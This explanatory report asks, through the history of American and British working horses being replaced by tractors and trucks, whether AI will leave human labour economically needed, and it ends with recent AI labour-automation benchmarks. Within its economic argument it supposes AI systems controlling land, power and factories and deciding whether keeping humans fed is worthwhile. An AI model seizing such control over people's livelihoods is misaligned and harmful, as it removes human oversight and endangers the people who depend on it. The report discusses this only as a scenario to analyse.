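# What the decline of working horses suggests about whether the economy will keep needing human labour

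## The claim that cheap labour will keep humans in work, and why horses test it

Between about 1910 and 1960, tractors, trucks and cars took over almost all the work that horses and mules had done in the United States. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 essay by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee, gives figures of more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and three million horses in 1960. Economists have returned to this episode several times since the 1960s, usually to ask whether machines could one day replace human workers as engines replaced horses and mules.

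One common argument is that people will stay in work because their labour can always get cheaper. On this view, if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots became better than people at every task, wages would fall until people were worth hiring again, and they would do the tasks where the machines' advantage was smallest. The argument has respectable economics behind it. It also seems to apply to horses, so they are a useful test of it.

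### Three claims that sound alike

"Cheap labour will keep humans in work" can mean several things, and people who defend one version often end up relying on another.

The most modest version, the positive-price claim, is that somebody will always pay something for an hour of human labour.

The living-wage claim is that the price of human labour will also be high enough to live on. That can mean enough for a decent living or, much lower, a subsistence wage, which just covers a person's upkeep cost. Upkeep cost is what it takes each year to keep a worker alive and fit for work, including food, shelter, care and the land needed to provide them.

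According to the retention claim, if AI systems rather than people controlled the land, power stations and factories, they would keep humans around because human labour is cheap. The systems would not need to pay wages. They would feed the humans, take what they produced, and decide whether the arrangement was worth continuing.

A small example shows how the positive-price claim can be true while the living-wage and retention claims are false. An island has one machine and one worker. In a day, the machine can bake 100 loaves or weave 20 baskets, and the worker can bake 2 loaves or weave 1 basket. The machine is better at both jobs, which economists call an absolute advantage. But each basket the machine weaves means 5 fewer loaves, while each basket the worker weaves means only 2 fewer. Those forgone loaves are the basket's opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. The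 worker's opportunity cost is lower, so the worker has a comparative advantage in baskets, and the machine's owner does best by having the worker weave and the machine bake.

The one basket a worker weaves by hand in a day frees the machine to bake 5 more loaves. The worker's marginal product, the extra output from having one more worker, is therefore worth 5 loaves a day, and the owner will pay up to that much.

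Now suppose the worker needs 8 loaves a day to live. The worker still has a comparative advantage, and the labour still has a positive price, but that price is 3 loaves short of subsistence. If the owner also controls all the bread and has to decide whether to keep feeding the worker, doing so loses the owner 3 loaves a day. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job once both parties are there, but whether it is worthwhile to keep both also depends on upkeep.

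The example also shows why economists argue so much about substitutes. One machine replaces 50 workers at baking but only 20 at weaving. Because the rate differs between tasks, machine and worker are imperfect substitutes, and the worker's advantage comes entirely from that difference. If the machine becomes ten times better at both jobs, the worker's day is still worth 5 loaves. If it improves only at weaving, to 50 baskets a day, it replaces 50 workers at either job, and the two become perfect substitutes. A basket is then worth 2 loaves no matter who weaves it, and the worker's day falls in value from 5 loaves to 2. A smaller improvement can therefore reduce the worker's pay more than a larger one if it removes the difference between tasks.

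In a real economy, unlike on this island, people build more machines, bread gets cheaper, and upkeep costs change. But none of this guarantees that a wage will stay above the cost of upkeep, because the two are separate prices. The economics website Econlib made a related point in May 2026, that comparative advantage explains why both sides gain from sharing work but not how they divide the gain. Its example was a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at everything and still has the apprentice wind the bobbins.

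### Where the horse comparison came from

The English economist David Ricardo, who formalised comparative advantage in 1817, did not think it made workers safe. By 1821 he had changed his mind about machinery and decided it could harm labourers as a class. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote a private letter from that year in which he wrote that if machinery could do all of labour's work, "there would be no demand for labor."

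Wassily Leontief, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, introduced the comparison with horses in December 1966, in a review of a federal commission's report on automation for The New York Review of Books. The commission had concluded that if the government kept total spending high enough, displaced workers would find other jobs, provided that they were willing and able to move. Leontief replied by imagining a "National (Horse) Commission" sitting in 1907, when the motor car was new. Its staff would have seen decades of growing horse employment and a rising ration of oats per head, and would have projected that both would continue. They might even have expected farming to employ more horses, since tractors had not yet appeared.

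In the less quoted second half of the fable, Leontief pointed out that as horses left the farms and harvests grew, official statistics would have shown output per horse soaring. Output per horse is an average, so it rises when a growing harvest is divided by a shrinking number of horses. It doesn't measure the marginal product, which is how much output a farmer would lose by selling one more horse. For the same reason, rising output per worker doesn't prove that workers' jobs are safe.

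Leontief wrote that people "conceivably could" share the horses' fate, but that nobody would allow it. He also remarked that horses with stocks, bonds or real estate would have continued to prosper after the last draft animal lost its job. He saw the ownership of the machines' output as the open question, and he expected voters in a rich democracy to decide much of it.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) conceded that a drastic general wage cut would slow the spread of labour-saving machines for a while, but said the old trend would resume without special barriers. In "The Distribution of Work and Income", published in Scientific American's *Vol 247 Issue 3* (1982), he warned general readers that the working week was no longer getting shorter, a long trend that had eased earlier waves of displacement. In a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering,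 later reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he compared lower wages to smaller rations of oats for horses. Cutting the ration could delay the switch to tractors, but he expected tractors to go on improving without limit, while rations and wages "have definite limits", and narrow ones in the human case.

That is still the most direct reply to the cheap-labour argument. A worker can compete with an improving machine by accepting less only until the pay reaches upkeep cost, and the machine may go on improving after that. (Leontief assumed the limitless improvement; he did not show it.)

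Gregory Clark, an economic historian, made the same point more briefly in his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*, in a passage that Greenspun (2008) quotes in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* England's working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, well after the Industrial Revolution, and numbered fewer than two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed employed, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed." In this report's terms, the positive-price claim held for English horses throughout, but the living-wage claim failed.

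### Why the warning looked wrong

For decades Leontief's warning seemed to be another false alarm. Walsh (2023), in *More than programming?*, describes a March 1964 memorandum in which prominent scientists and writers warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. The American economy has added more than 70 million jobs since. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a forecast that by 2025 as little as 2 percent of the world's labour force might be enough to produce everything people wanted. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, looked back at Leontief's 1983 warning in a Project Syndicate column and observed that two centuries of invention had produced no sharply rising trend in unemployment. Elsewhere, according to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), he thought it unlikely that millions of workers were "headed to the glue factory like discarded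 horses."

The economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) made the fullest case against the alarm in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. They argued persuasively that nineteenth-century machines could replace only a limited set of human activities and raised demand for other workers, such as mechanics to repair the machines, supervisors to run the factories and accountants to keep the books. New products then created whole industries that no economist of the time had foreseen. The historians acknowledged that the adjustment was painful, since by many estimates wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

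Mokyr and colleagues based their view of the future on theory as well as history. They called it "nonsensical" to suppose that computers and robots could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in all activities, and they thought that comparative advantage "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks. They are right about the arithmetic. If the island's worker gives up fewer loaves per basket than the machine does, the machine must give up fewer baskets per loaf, so neither can have the comparative advantage in both. But the same arithmetic applies to a horse and a tractor. Nor does having a useful task mean earning enough to live on, and Mokyr and colleagues came close to saying so when they wrote that some classes of workers might need redistribution to top up their wages.

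The usual reassurance is that machines cut costs, prices fall, and consumers spend the savings on something else, which creates work for the people displaced. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* criticised their article for not discussing "peak horse", and asked why the same reasoning should not apply just as well to horses and the oats, apples and grooming they need. Working horses declined anyway, so the reasoning is not airtight.

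Brynjolfsson and McAfee made the historical case for that reply in the same year. Between 1840 and 1900 the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach. An observer in 1900 could have cited those sixty years to mock pessimists for a "lump of equine labor fallacy", the mistake of thinking that there is only a fixed amount of work for horses. The internal combustion engine would then have proved the observer wrong. Brynjolfsson and McAfee are still more hopeful about people than about horses, largely because people want some services from other people, and because people can own capital, vote and revolt.

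A long run of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It is good evidence about machines that replace some abilities and leave others scarce, but it provides almost none about a machine that replaces nearly all of them, because nobody had one to observe.

That gap is the main reason the comparison returned. Even Mokyr and colleagues granted that future machines might reason, read or make snap decisions, which earlier ones could not, and that it was "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different for large parts of the labour market. By the mid-2020s the leading AI companies were describing their products in those terms. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defended his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all economically valuable work, would not make human labour worthless. He reported that horses were among the most common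 objections. A year later, in *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) called the comparison a popular argument and attributed its force to AI developers' talk of a general substitute for labour, a premise he disputes.

### What one case can settle

Walsh writes that no fundamental law of economics requires new technologies to create as many jobs as they destroy, and offers horses as the example. Using horses this way is sound, because a single counterexample disproves a supposed law that covers it. The cheap-labour argument in its general form does cover horses, since its only premises are two producers, two tasks and a difference in opportunity costs. If those premises guaranteed a living to the less productive party, they would have guaranteed one to horses.

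A defender of the claim can answer that people differ from horses in some way that matters, and that may well be true. But the argument then depends on that difference, so the defender has to explain why it will last and why it is worth more than it costs to support a person.

The horse record cannot provide a forecast of the demand for human labour. It covers one kind of animal, used mainly for pulling and carrying, and one family of machines that became good at both. It cannot show how fast or how unevenly AI will improve, or what people will want to buy when most goods are cheap.

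The parallel with horses is closer for the retention claim than for the living-wage claim. A horse never drew a wage, and its owner controlled the feed, took the work, and decided each year whether to keep the animal, sell it or breed from it. The retention claim describes nearly the same situation, with an AI system in the owner's place. The living-wage claim concerns people, who may still have savings, relatives, a pension or a vote when their pay drops below subsistence.

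## How many horses worked, and how fast their numbers fell

Published figures for the peak number of American horses range from about 21 million to more than 27 million, with peak years from 1915 to 1923. The figures differ because they count different animals, and few of them are wrong. Taking the peak from one series and the low point from another can make the decline look much faster or slower than it was.

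### Why sources name different peaks

The number of horses on farms peaked at 21.4 million at the beginning of 1915, then fell for 29 straight years, according to *Horses*, a short newspaper item from 1944. Mules, which did much of the field work in the South, increased until 1925, when there were 5.9 million. Because mules were still increasing, the combined farm total peaked later than horses alone. *Reshaping the Landscape*, by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001), puts that peak at 26.7 million in 1918.

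They also give a peak of 20.7 million in 1923 for workstock, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) term for horses and mules old enough to work, counted from age three. Workstock peaked five years after the total because a drop in breeding first reduces the number of foals, while animals born in earlier years are still reaching working age. Workstock is the better measure of how many animals worked, but most writers use the total.

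Neither number includes the animals in cities and mines. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives census counts on and off farms that total 27.5 million horses and mules in 1910 and 27.3 million in 1920. The total probably peaked between those two years. In 1918, when farms had 26.7 million animals, at least two million more were probably working elsewhere, so the national total must have been close to 29 million.

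The farm census took place only every ten years until 1920, so sources that rely on it alone miss a peak between censuses. USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, a summary written for the 1959 census, therefore describes a fall from a peak of more than 25 million in 1920.

Smaller disagreements between the figures arise because the census date moved from June to April and then to January. About 85 percent of foals are born between March and June, so the date affects how many young animals are counted. The yearly estimates could also become very inaccurate between censuses. They put the farm herd at 15.8 million in 1899, but a year later the census found 21.5 million.

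The table below lists the two farm series separately. The census counts come from USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The yearly estimates from 1920 to 1958 come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, by the USDA economist Csorba (1959), and the 1960 figure comes from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007). The last column divides the farm herd, taken from the yearly estimates where available, by the census population.

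| Year | On farms, census (millions) | On farms, yearly estimate (millions) | Off farms (millions) | Farm horses and mules per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | – | – | 254 |
| 1860 | 7.4 | – | 1.2 (horses only) | 235 |
| 1880 | 12.2 | – | – | 243 |
| 1900 | 21.5 | – | 3.1 | 283 |
| 1910 | 24.0 | – | 3.45 | 261 |
| 1918 | – | 26.7 | – | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 2.1 | 243 |
| 1925 | 22.1 | – | 0.4 (disputed) | – |
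| 1930 | 18.9 | 19.1 | – | 156 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 14.5 | – | 110 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 7.8 | – | 52 |
| 1958 | – | 3.3 | – | – |
| 1960 | – | 3.1 | – | 17 |

### Eighty years up, forty years down

Between 1840 and 1900 the farm herd grew fivefold, a little less than the sixfold growth that Brynjolfsson and McAfee reported. Much of the increase came in areas that were being settled. In the states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Missouri and Kansas, the herd grew from about 200,000 in 1840 to 7.8 million in 1920, which accounted for more than a third of the national gain.

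The nineteenth-century boom in working horses mostly reflected population growth. There was roughly one farm horse or mule for every four Americans in 1840, and the ratio was about the same in 1920, after a modest high around 1900.

The number of horses and mules kept rising for almost two decades after the ratio turned. Farms had 23.6 million of them in 1907, the year Leontief chose for his imaginary horse commission. The commission's forecast of further growth would have been correct until 1918.

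The decline took about forty years and was fairly even in absolute numbers. Farms lost around 660,000 animals a year in the 1920s, 465,000 in the 1930s, 670,000 in the 1940s and 550,000 a year from 1950 to 1958. The slower decline in the 1930s matches Olmstead and Rhode's finding that tractors spread more slowly during the Great Depression, then much faster during and just after the Second World War. The largest one-year drop in Csorba's figures, which are annual from 1940, was 979,000 animals between the 1946 and 1947 counts.

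The herd lost half a million or more animals a year, and as it shrank, those losses became a larger share of the animals that remained. The annual loss was just under 3 percent in the 1920s and 1930s, 6 percent in the 1940s and 10 percent in the 1950s. A horse still at work in 1950 was therefore much more likely to be lost from the herd in a given year than one in 1925.

Headcounts also understate how much the animals' economic importance had declined. Olmstead and Rhode estimated that animals accounted for 89 percent of the pulling power available from animals and tractors on American farms in 1920, 60 percent in 1930, 35 percent in 1940, 12 percent in 1950 and 3 percent in 1960. Farmers still kept more than half as many horses and mules in 1940 as in 1920, but the animals' share of available power had fallen by more than half because farmers had added so many tractors. Total farm power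 more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960, while the area of harvested cropland stayed roughly the same.

Many of the last animals counted hardly worked. Csorba describes a 1956 survey in which about 15 percent of farm horses and mules did no work or were used only for riding. Two-thirds of the farms that used workstock did so on fewer than ten days in the year. The 3.3 million animals counted in 1958 therefore represented far fewer than 3.3 million full-time jobs. After 1960 the counts are no longer a useful measure of work because, as Kilby explains, people were by then starting to keep horses mainly for recreation, and USDA's surveys missed many of those.

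### Cities first, the South last

Horse numbers fell earlier and much faster off farms than on them. Olmstead and Rhode give 3.45 million non-farm animals in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The number fell 38 percent between 1910 and 1920, while the farm herd was still growing. It then fell 82 percent between 1920 and 1925, while the farm herd shrank by only about 12 percent.

The 1925 figure is an estimate by a USDA statistician, C. L. Harlan, and other sources from the time don't fit it well. A mid-1920s article in Time magazine gave a figure of 1.8 million city horses but called it the "usual number", which suggests an old figure carried forward. The 1920 census had found a similar number, 1.7 million, off farms. A December 1936 editorial in a farm magazine, The Southern Planter, is harder to dismiss. *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936* (2013)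 reprints the editorial, which gives a figure of 500,000 animals in non-farm work, more than Harlan estimated for 1925.

The acreage used to grow feed provides a rough check on the headcounts. According to Olmstead and Rhode, feeding the animals off farms took the crops from 14 million acres in 1915 and 2 million in 1930. If each animal ate about as much in both years, six out of seven were gone by 1930, leaving between 400,000 and 500,000. The check is weak because USDA may have calculated the acreage from its own headcounts. The number of animals working in cities had almost certainly collapsed by 1930, but it is less certain whether most of the decline came before or after 1925.

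The decline in horses and mules on southern farms lagged the decline on northern farms by ten years or more. Between 1920 and 1940, northern farms lost half of their horses and mules, and southern farms lost a third. By 1950, the North had 21 percent of its 1920 herd left, the West 29 percent, and the South 47 percent.

The gap was widest in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, which the census groups as the East South Central states. Their herd grew slightly between 1935 and 1940, from 1.69 million to 1.71 million, while the states from Ohio to Wisconsin lost 16 percent of theirs. Fewer than 4 percent of farms in the four southern states had a tractor in 1940, compared with 40 percent in the Ohio-to-Wisconsin group. The South caught up quickly after the war, and the same four states lost 63 percent of their animals between 1950 and 1959.

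As the number of horses and mules fell, those that remained became more concentrated in the south-east. Csorba found that the south-eastern states, where labour was cheap and many cotton and tobacco plots were small, held 17 percent of the country's horses and mules in 1920 and more than 38 percent in 1958. Tractors replaced farm labourers' mules in Mississippi and wheat farmers' teams in Kansas at very different times, and the national total averages over that difference.

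### Britain

The number of farm horses in Britain fell over much the same period as in America, though tractors came later to Britain. *Horses on Farms Today* (Evans, 1951), a University of Nottingham study, reports nearly one million working horses on the farms of England and Wales in 1910, 549,000 in 1939 and 289,000 in 1950. The number fell by about 71 percent in those forty years, compared with about 68 percent for American farm horses.

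The number of working horses in Britain fell slowly at first. *The agricultural output of England and Wales 1925*, an official report, shows working farm horses falling from 823,000 in 1921 to 773,000 in 1925. Evans attributed the losses before the late 1930s mainly to a shrinking area of ploughed land and to motor transport on the roads. The decline sped up once tractors became a serious rival, around the start of the Second World War. A minister's written answer in Hansard (1951), the parliamentary record, gives 724,000 farm horses in the United Kingdom in June 1939 and 397,000 in June 1950, a loss of 45 percent in eleven years.

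As in the United States, horses' share of the work fell faster than their number. Evans estimated that horses provided 69 percent of the pulling power on farms in England and Wales in 1925, 39 percent in 1939 and 5 percent in 1950.

None of this can confirm Clark's figure of 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901. Another minister told Parliament that the government's only returns covered horses on agricultural holdings (Hansard, 1953). If Clark's total is about right, those returns leave out most of the country's working horses, including nearly all those in towns. Evans does give figures for the City of London, where horses drew 77 percent of the vehicles entering in 1911 and less than 1 percent by about 1950.

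### Did nine in ten vanish between 1930 and 1950?

In a December 2025 essay, Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used horses to argue that a technology can improve steadily for a long time without hurting workers, and then replace them quickly. He wrote that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly, and that 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

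The 90 percent figure is wrong for 1930 to 1950, when the farm herd fell from 19.1 million to 7.8 million, or by 59 percent. Including city horses barely changes this, because most of them had gone before 1930. Adding half a million to the starting figure and none to the final one raises the fall only to about 60 percent. Even in Illinois, where tractors spread early, the herd shrank by only 78 percent.

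Accounting for population growth closes some of the gap, but not all of it. The United States had about one farm horse or mule for every six people in 1930 and one for every nineteen in 1950, a fall of two-thirds per person. A fall of nearly 90 percent took 42 years. The number of farm horses and mules dropped from 26.7 million in 1918 to about three million in 1960, a decline of 88 or 89 percent.

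The pace of the decline affects the lesson people draw from the comparison. A workforce that loses nine-tenths of its jobs in twenty years has little time to respond. Forty-two years is about the length of a human career, and for the first half of that period there was still work for most American farm horses.

The first half of Jones's point still holds. Engines improved for decades while the number of horses kept growing, so anyone who tracked only that number, like Brynjolfsson and McAfee's observer in 1900, would have had almost no warning of the decline. Horses per person fell slightly after 1900, but that was easy to explain away.

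The evidence on how suddenly engines displaced horses is more mixed than the national count suggests. Horses live for many years, and farmers who had stopped wanting new ones often went on using those they owned. Olmstead and Rhode make this argument about tractors. They treat the change as the gradual replacement of old capital, and conclude that the real shift to the new technology was "far more rapid" than historians had generally thought. The city figures also suggest a rapid shift, if Harlan's estimate is even roughly right. Engines may well have overtaken horses abruptly in particular jobs or places, but they did so at different dates, and together these changes produced a national decline that lasted four decades.

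## How engines took over horses' tasks one by one

The first engines to compete with horses for work ended up creating more work for them. In early 1830, shortly before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, 29 coaches a day ran between the two cities, but by 1833 only one did. According to a passage from the Annual Register of 1832, reprinted in The Peel Web's *The benefits of railways*, the 29 coaches (22 regular and about seven extras) could carry 688 people a day if every seat was full. The railway carried 700,000 people in its first eighteen months, or nearly 1,300 a day, though the Register gives a daily figure of 1,070. An inside seat cost ten shillings by coach and five by train.

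Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to the historian F. M. L. Thompson. Horses carried the railways' passengers and goods to and from stations. For example, trains brought fish to London from as far away as Hull and Grimsby, and horse-drawn carts took it from the terminus to the wholesale market, according to The History of London's *Horses and carriages in the Victorian era*. Thompson wrote that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". A history blog that quotes him, *horse drawn society* (2008), also shows that this demand raised prices. The London and South Western Railway paid 23 percent more for a certain type of horse in 1872 (£54 17s) than in 1867 (£44 10s).

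Economists call two inputs complements when using more of one raises demand for the other. The railway replaced horses on the main road but was a complement to them at either end of the line. Suppose moving a load between two towns takes ten horse-days on the road and one horse-day of local carting. If a railway takes over the road work and traffic stays the same, horses lose ten-elevenths of their work. But if cheap transport makes traffic grow more than elevenfold, and the railway cannot do the carting, horses end up with more work than before.

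Railways were not the only cause of the quadrupling. The count starts in 1851, when most of the competing coaches had already gone, so it leaves out the work horses lost with them. Cities were also growing. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, attributes the early twentieth-century peak in British horse transport to urban horse-buses and horse-trams as well as short-distance haulage for trains and ships. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web, while its human population grew only about sixfold.

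### Trucks and cars took the road work

Railways had created more work for horses, which hauled goods between stations and shops. Motor trucks could make the same trips, so no step of the journey needed a horse any more. This is the simplest explanation for why city horses disappeared so much faster than farm horses after 1910.

Farm horses lost their road work early too, and for many it was the first job engines took over. By about 1930, roughly 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car and 25 percent had a tractor, according to Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017). Olmstead and Rhode report government estimates that, compared with the years around 1920, cars and trucks saved farmers 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel in 1944, and tractors saved 940 million hours of field work.

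### From the plough to the corn rows

Field work was harder to mechanise because it consisted of many different jobs. In 1900 horses pulled ploughs, harrows, planters, cultivators, mowers and reapers. Ploughing needed the most power. White (2008), in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, puts it at 60 percent of the power used in a year to grow wheat, and says farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for the ploughing season. A machine that could only plough was therefore worth buying if it cost less than the extra horses.

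The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902. They weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and could do little more than plough, harrow and drive stationary machinery, such as threshers, by belt. Later models and parts let tractors do other jobs. The table combines the accounts of White, Gross, and Olmstead and Rhode, whose dates sometimes differ by a year.

| Machine or part | Year | Horse work it replaced |
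|---|---|---|
| Early petrol tractors | 1902 | Ploughing and harrowing, mainly on large farms |
| Fordson | 1917 | Ploughing, harrowing and pulling grain harvesters on ordinary farms |
| Power take-off | after 1922 | Pulling harvesting machines that needed power for their moving parts |
| Farmall | 1924 (prototypes), 1925 (on sale) | Cultivating between rows of growing corn and cotton |
| Rubber tyres | 1932 | Hauling, and work on widely separated fields |
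| One-plough tractor | 1934 | General work on farms with a single horse or mule |
| Three-point hitch | 1938 | Ploughing on uneven ground |

The Fordson, Henry Ford's mass-produced tractor, was small and cheap, worked with the ploughs and harrows farmers already owned, and made up three-quarters of American tractor sales in the early 1920s. But corn and cotton farmers have to cultivate, which means drawing small blades between the rows to kill weeds while the crop is growing, and the Fordson sat so low that it would have flattened the plants.

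Gross cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing common grains but only 38 percent in row crops. On a corn farm, the jobs a tractor couldn't do required four to six horses, and five or six horses could run the whole farm. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell one or two horses at most, and perhaps none. The tractor was better at ploughing, but the farmer had to keep the horses for cultivating anyway and might as well use them for ploughing and the other jobs too.

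This also meant that a farm could stop needing its horses all at once. The Farmall, made by International Harvester, had high clearance and adjustable wheels, and could plough and cultivate. The company had started work on a general-purpose tractor by 1919. The project nearly ended in 1921, when executives voted to stop its funding, but it survived on money that the president had set aside. Ford had no such programme. Farmers and economists watching the market in 1921 could have seen which job was keeping horses on corn farms, but they would have had no good way to guess how long it would do so.

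Gross tested how much the change mattered by comparing more than a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of farmland planted with wheat. The increase was unrelated to the share planted with corn. In the 1930s, after general-purpose tractors arrived, the pattern reversed and corn counties caught up. The result held when he allowed for farm size, credit, New Deal payments, the Dust Bowl and the spread of hybrid corn. He estimates that if early tractors had spread through corn country as quickly as through wheat country, the Midwest would have had about a quarter more tractor-owning farms in 1930. Prices also mattered, but a discount on a Fordson did little for corn farmers who still needed four horses for weeding.

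Tractors took over the remaining jobs less conspicuously. The power take-off, a shaft that carries power from the tractor's engine to the machine behind it, meant that a harvesting machine no longer had to draw power from one of its own wheels as it rolled along the ground. Rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years of their introduction 95 percent of new American tractors had them. The three-point hitch is harder to match with a single job, since tractors could already plough. But it kept the plough level on rough ground, and agricultural engineers told Olmstead and Rhode that it had transformed the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

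### A quarter-century of horses and tractors together

In 1915 International Harvester told farmers in a sales booklet, *Farm Power*, that "Some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. Prairie Farmer magazine told its readers the same year that tractor farming was meant to take the heavy burdens off horses, which would be in better condition and better spirits as a result. Tractor sellers had an obvious reason to reassure people who owned and liked horses, but the booklet was right about the tractors of 1915, and its claim held for most farms for another 25 years. By 1925 the company was already selling the Farmall, a tractor designed for lighter work such as cultivating row crops as well as for ploughing.

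The 1940 census shows how long farms' use of draft animals and tractors overlapped. That year, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 18.6 percent had both, and only 4.5 percent had a tractor but neither horses nor mules. Four out of five farms with a tractor still kept at least one horse or mule, so anyone who only counted farms would have concluded that horses were not in decline.

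Less than a quarter of farms had tractors, yet tractors already supplied 65 percent of all farm pulling power, measured by capacity rather than hours worked. The share was this high because a tractor was much more powerful than a horse and because tractors were concentrated on the farms that produced the most. More than three-quarters of farms with an output worth $6,000 to $9,999 had a tractor. By 1954 the share of farms with only tractors had risen to 37.6 percent, and the share with only animals had fallen to 17.4 percent.

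Olmstead and Rhode think farmers kept both horses and tractors mainly because tractors could still do only some of the work. A tractor replaced several horses at the plough but none in the corn rows. They also attribute some of the overlap to inertia, farmers' fondness for their animals, and falling horse and feed prices. As tractors improved, they could replace horses in more tasks. A horse in 1940 could pull as well as one in 1915, but there were far fewer jobs for which a tractor was a poor replacement.

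### Farmers rearranged their farms around the tractor

Farmers changed their farms as they adopted tractors, so comparing a horse and a tractor doing the same jobs on the same farm leaves out much of what happened. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of 120 acres each. In the Dakotas, 44 percent had, with an average of 139 acres. A tractor that stood idle for much of the year on 160 acres could cover its cost on 280.

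Farmers with too little land to justify a tractor could still buy one and plough for their neighbours for hire. Between 1905 and 1909, hired work made up about 44 percent of the ploughing done with petrol tractors in the western United States and Canada. From 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire, and owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it. Their neighbours could use a tractor without buying one, which may partly explain why nearly a quarter of farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, a larger share than in the 1920s. Many of those farms, however, were very small.

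Earlier economic historians had often taken farm size as given and asked how large a farm had to be for a tractor to pay. Olmstead and Rhode used state figures from 1920 to 1959 to estimate how farm size and tractor ownership affected each other. They found that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of tractor ownership by about 8 percent, and that tractor ownership had a smaller effect in making farms larger. Estimates based on a fixed size threshold would therefore have been too low for how many farmers would eventually buy tractors.

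Manufacturers also redesigned farm equipment. Horses had pulled combines, which reap and thresh grain in one pass, since the 1880s, but combines needed such large teams that few farmers outside the dry West used them. Tractors pulled them easily. Mechanical corn pickers followed in the 1920s and cotton pickers after the Second World War, and White argues that neither horses nor steam could have powered these machines efficiently. Railways had created new work that only horses could do, hauling goods to and from stations, but the new work that tractors created required an engine.

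### How long gaps in AI's abilities last

People who expect human work to survive often point to things that AI does badly. These gaps are real, and for a time they can even raise demand for people, as railways raised demand for horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that freelance projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours than others. That resembles the railways' effect on demand for horses, although clients with big projects may simply be more likely to ask for AI.

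*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how quickly the gaps can close. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

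In 2026, less than eight months later by the paper's own count, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for a successor released in November 2026, up from 17.9 percent for the version just before it. Some of the early rise came from a better setup for the agents. For the 15.8 percent result, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But a client choosing between an AI agent and a freelancer has no reason to care whether the improvement came from the model or the software around it.

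The index leaves out work that requires physical labour or dealing with other people, and the best model still fails on almost three projects in five. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that take people longer. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Tractors similarly took over the heaviest job on the farm decades before some of the light ones.

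A machine can do most of a job without replacing the person who does it. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested leading models on their own everyday work, and the two best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer in that position is rather like the corn farmer of 1922, who could have mechanised 38 percent of the operations and still needed nearly all of the horses.

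Physical work looks much slower to change. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Each year, robots have also become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't do. At that rate, in 34 years they would still be unable to do half of what they cannot do today.

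A gap in what a machine can do may last for decades or only a year or two. Railways depended on carts for about eighty years, but the Fordson's inability to weed corn lasted only eight, though both gaps were equally obvious at the start. Anyone who relies on a task to keep people in work because AI cannot do it today also needs some reason to think the gap will last, such as a physical obstacle, a high cost or a customer who wants a human.

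### When AI takes a step that people do better

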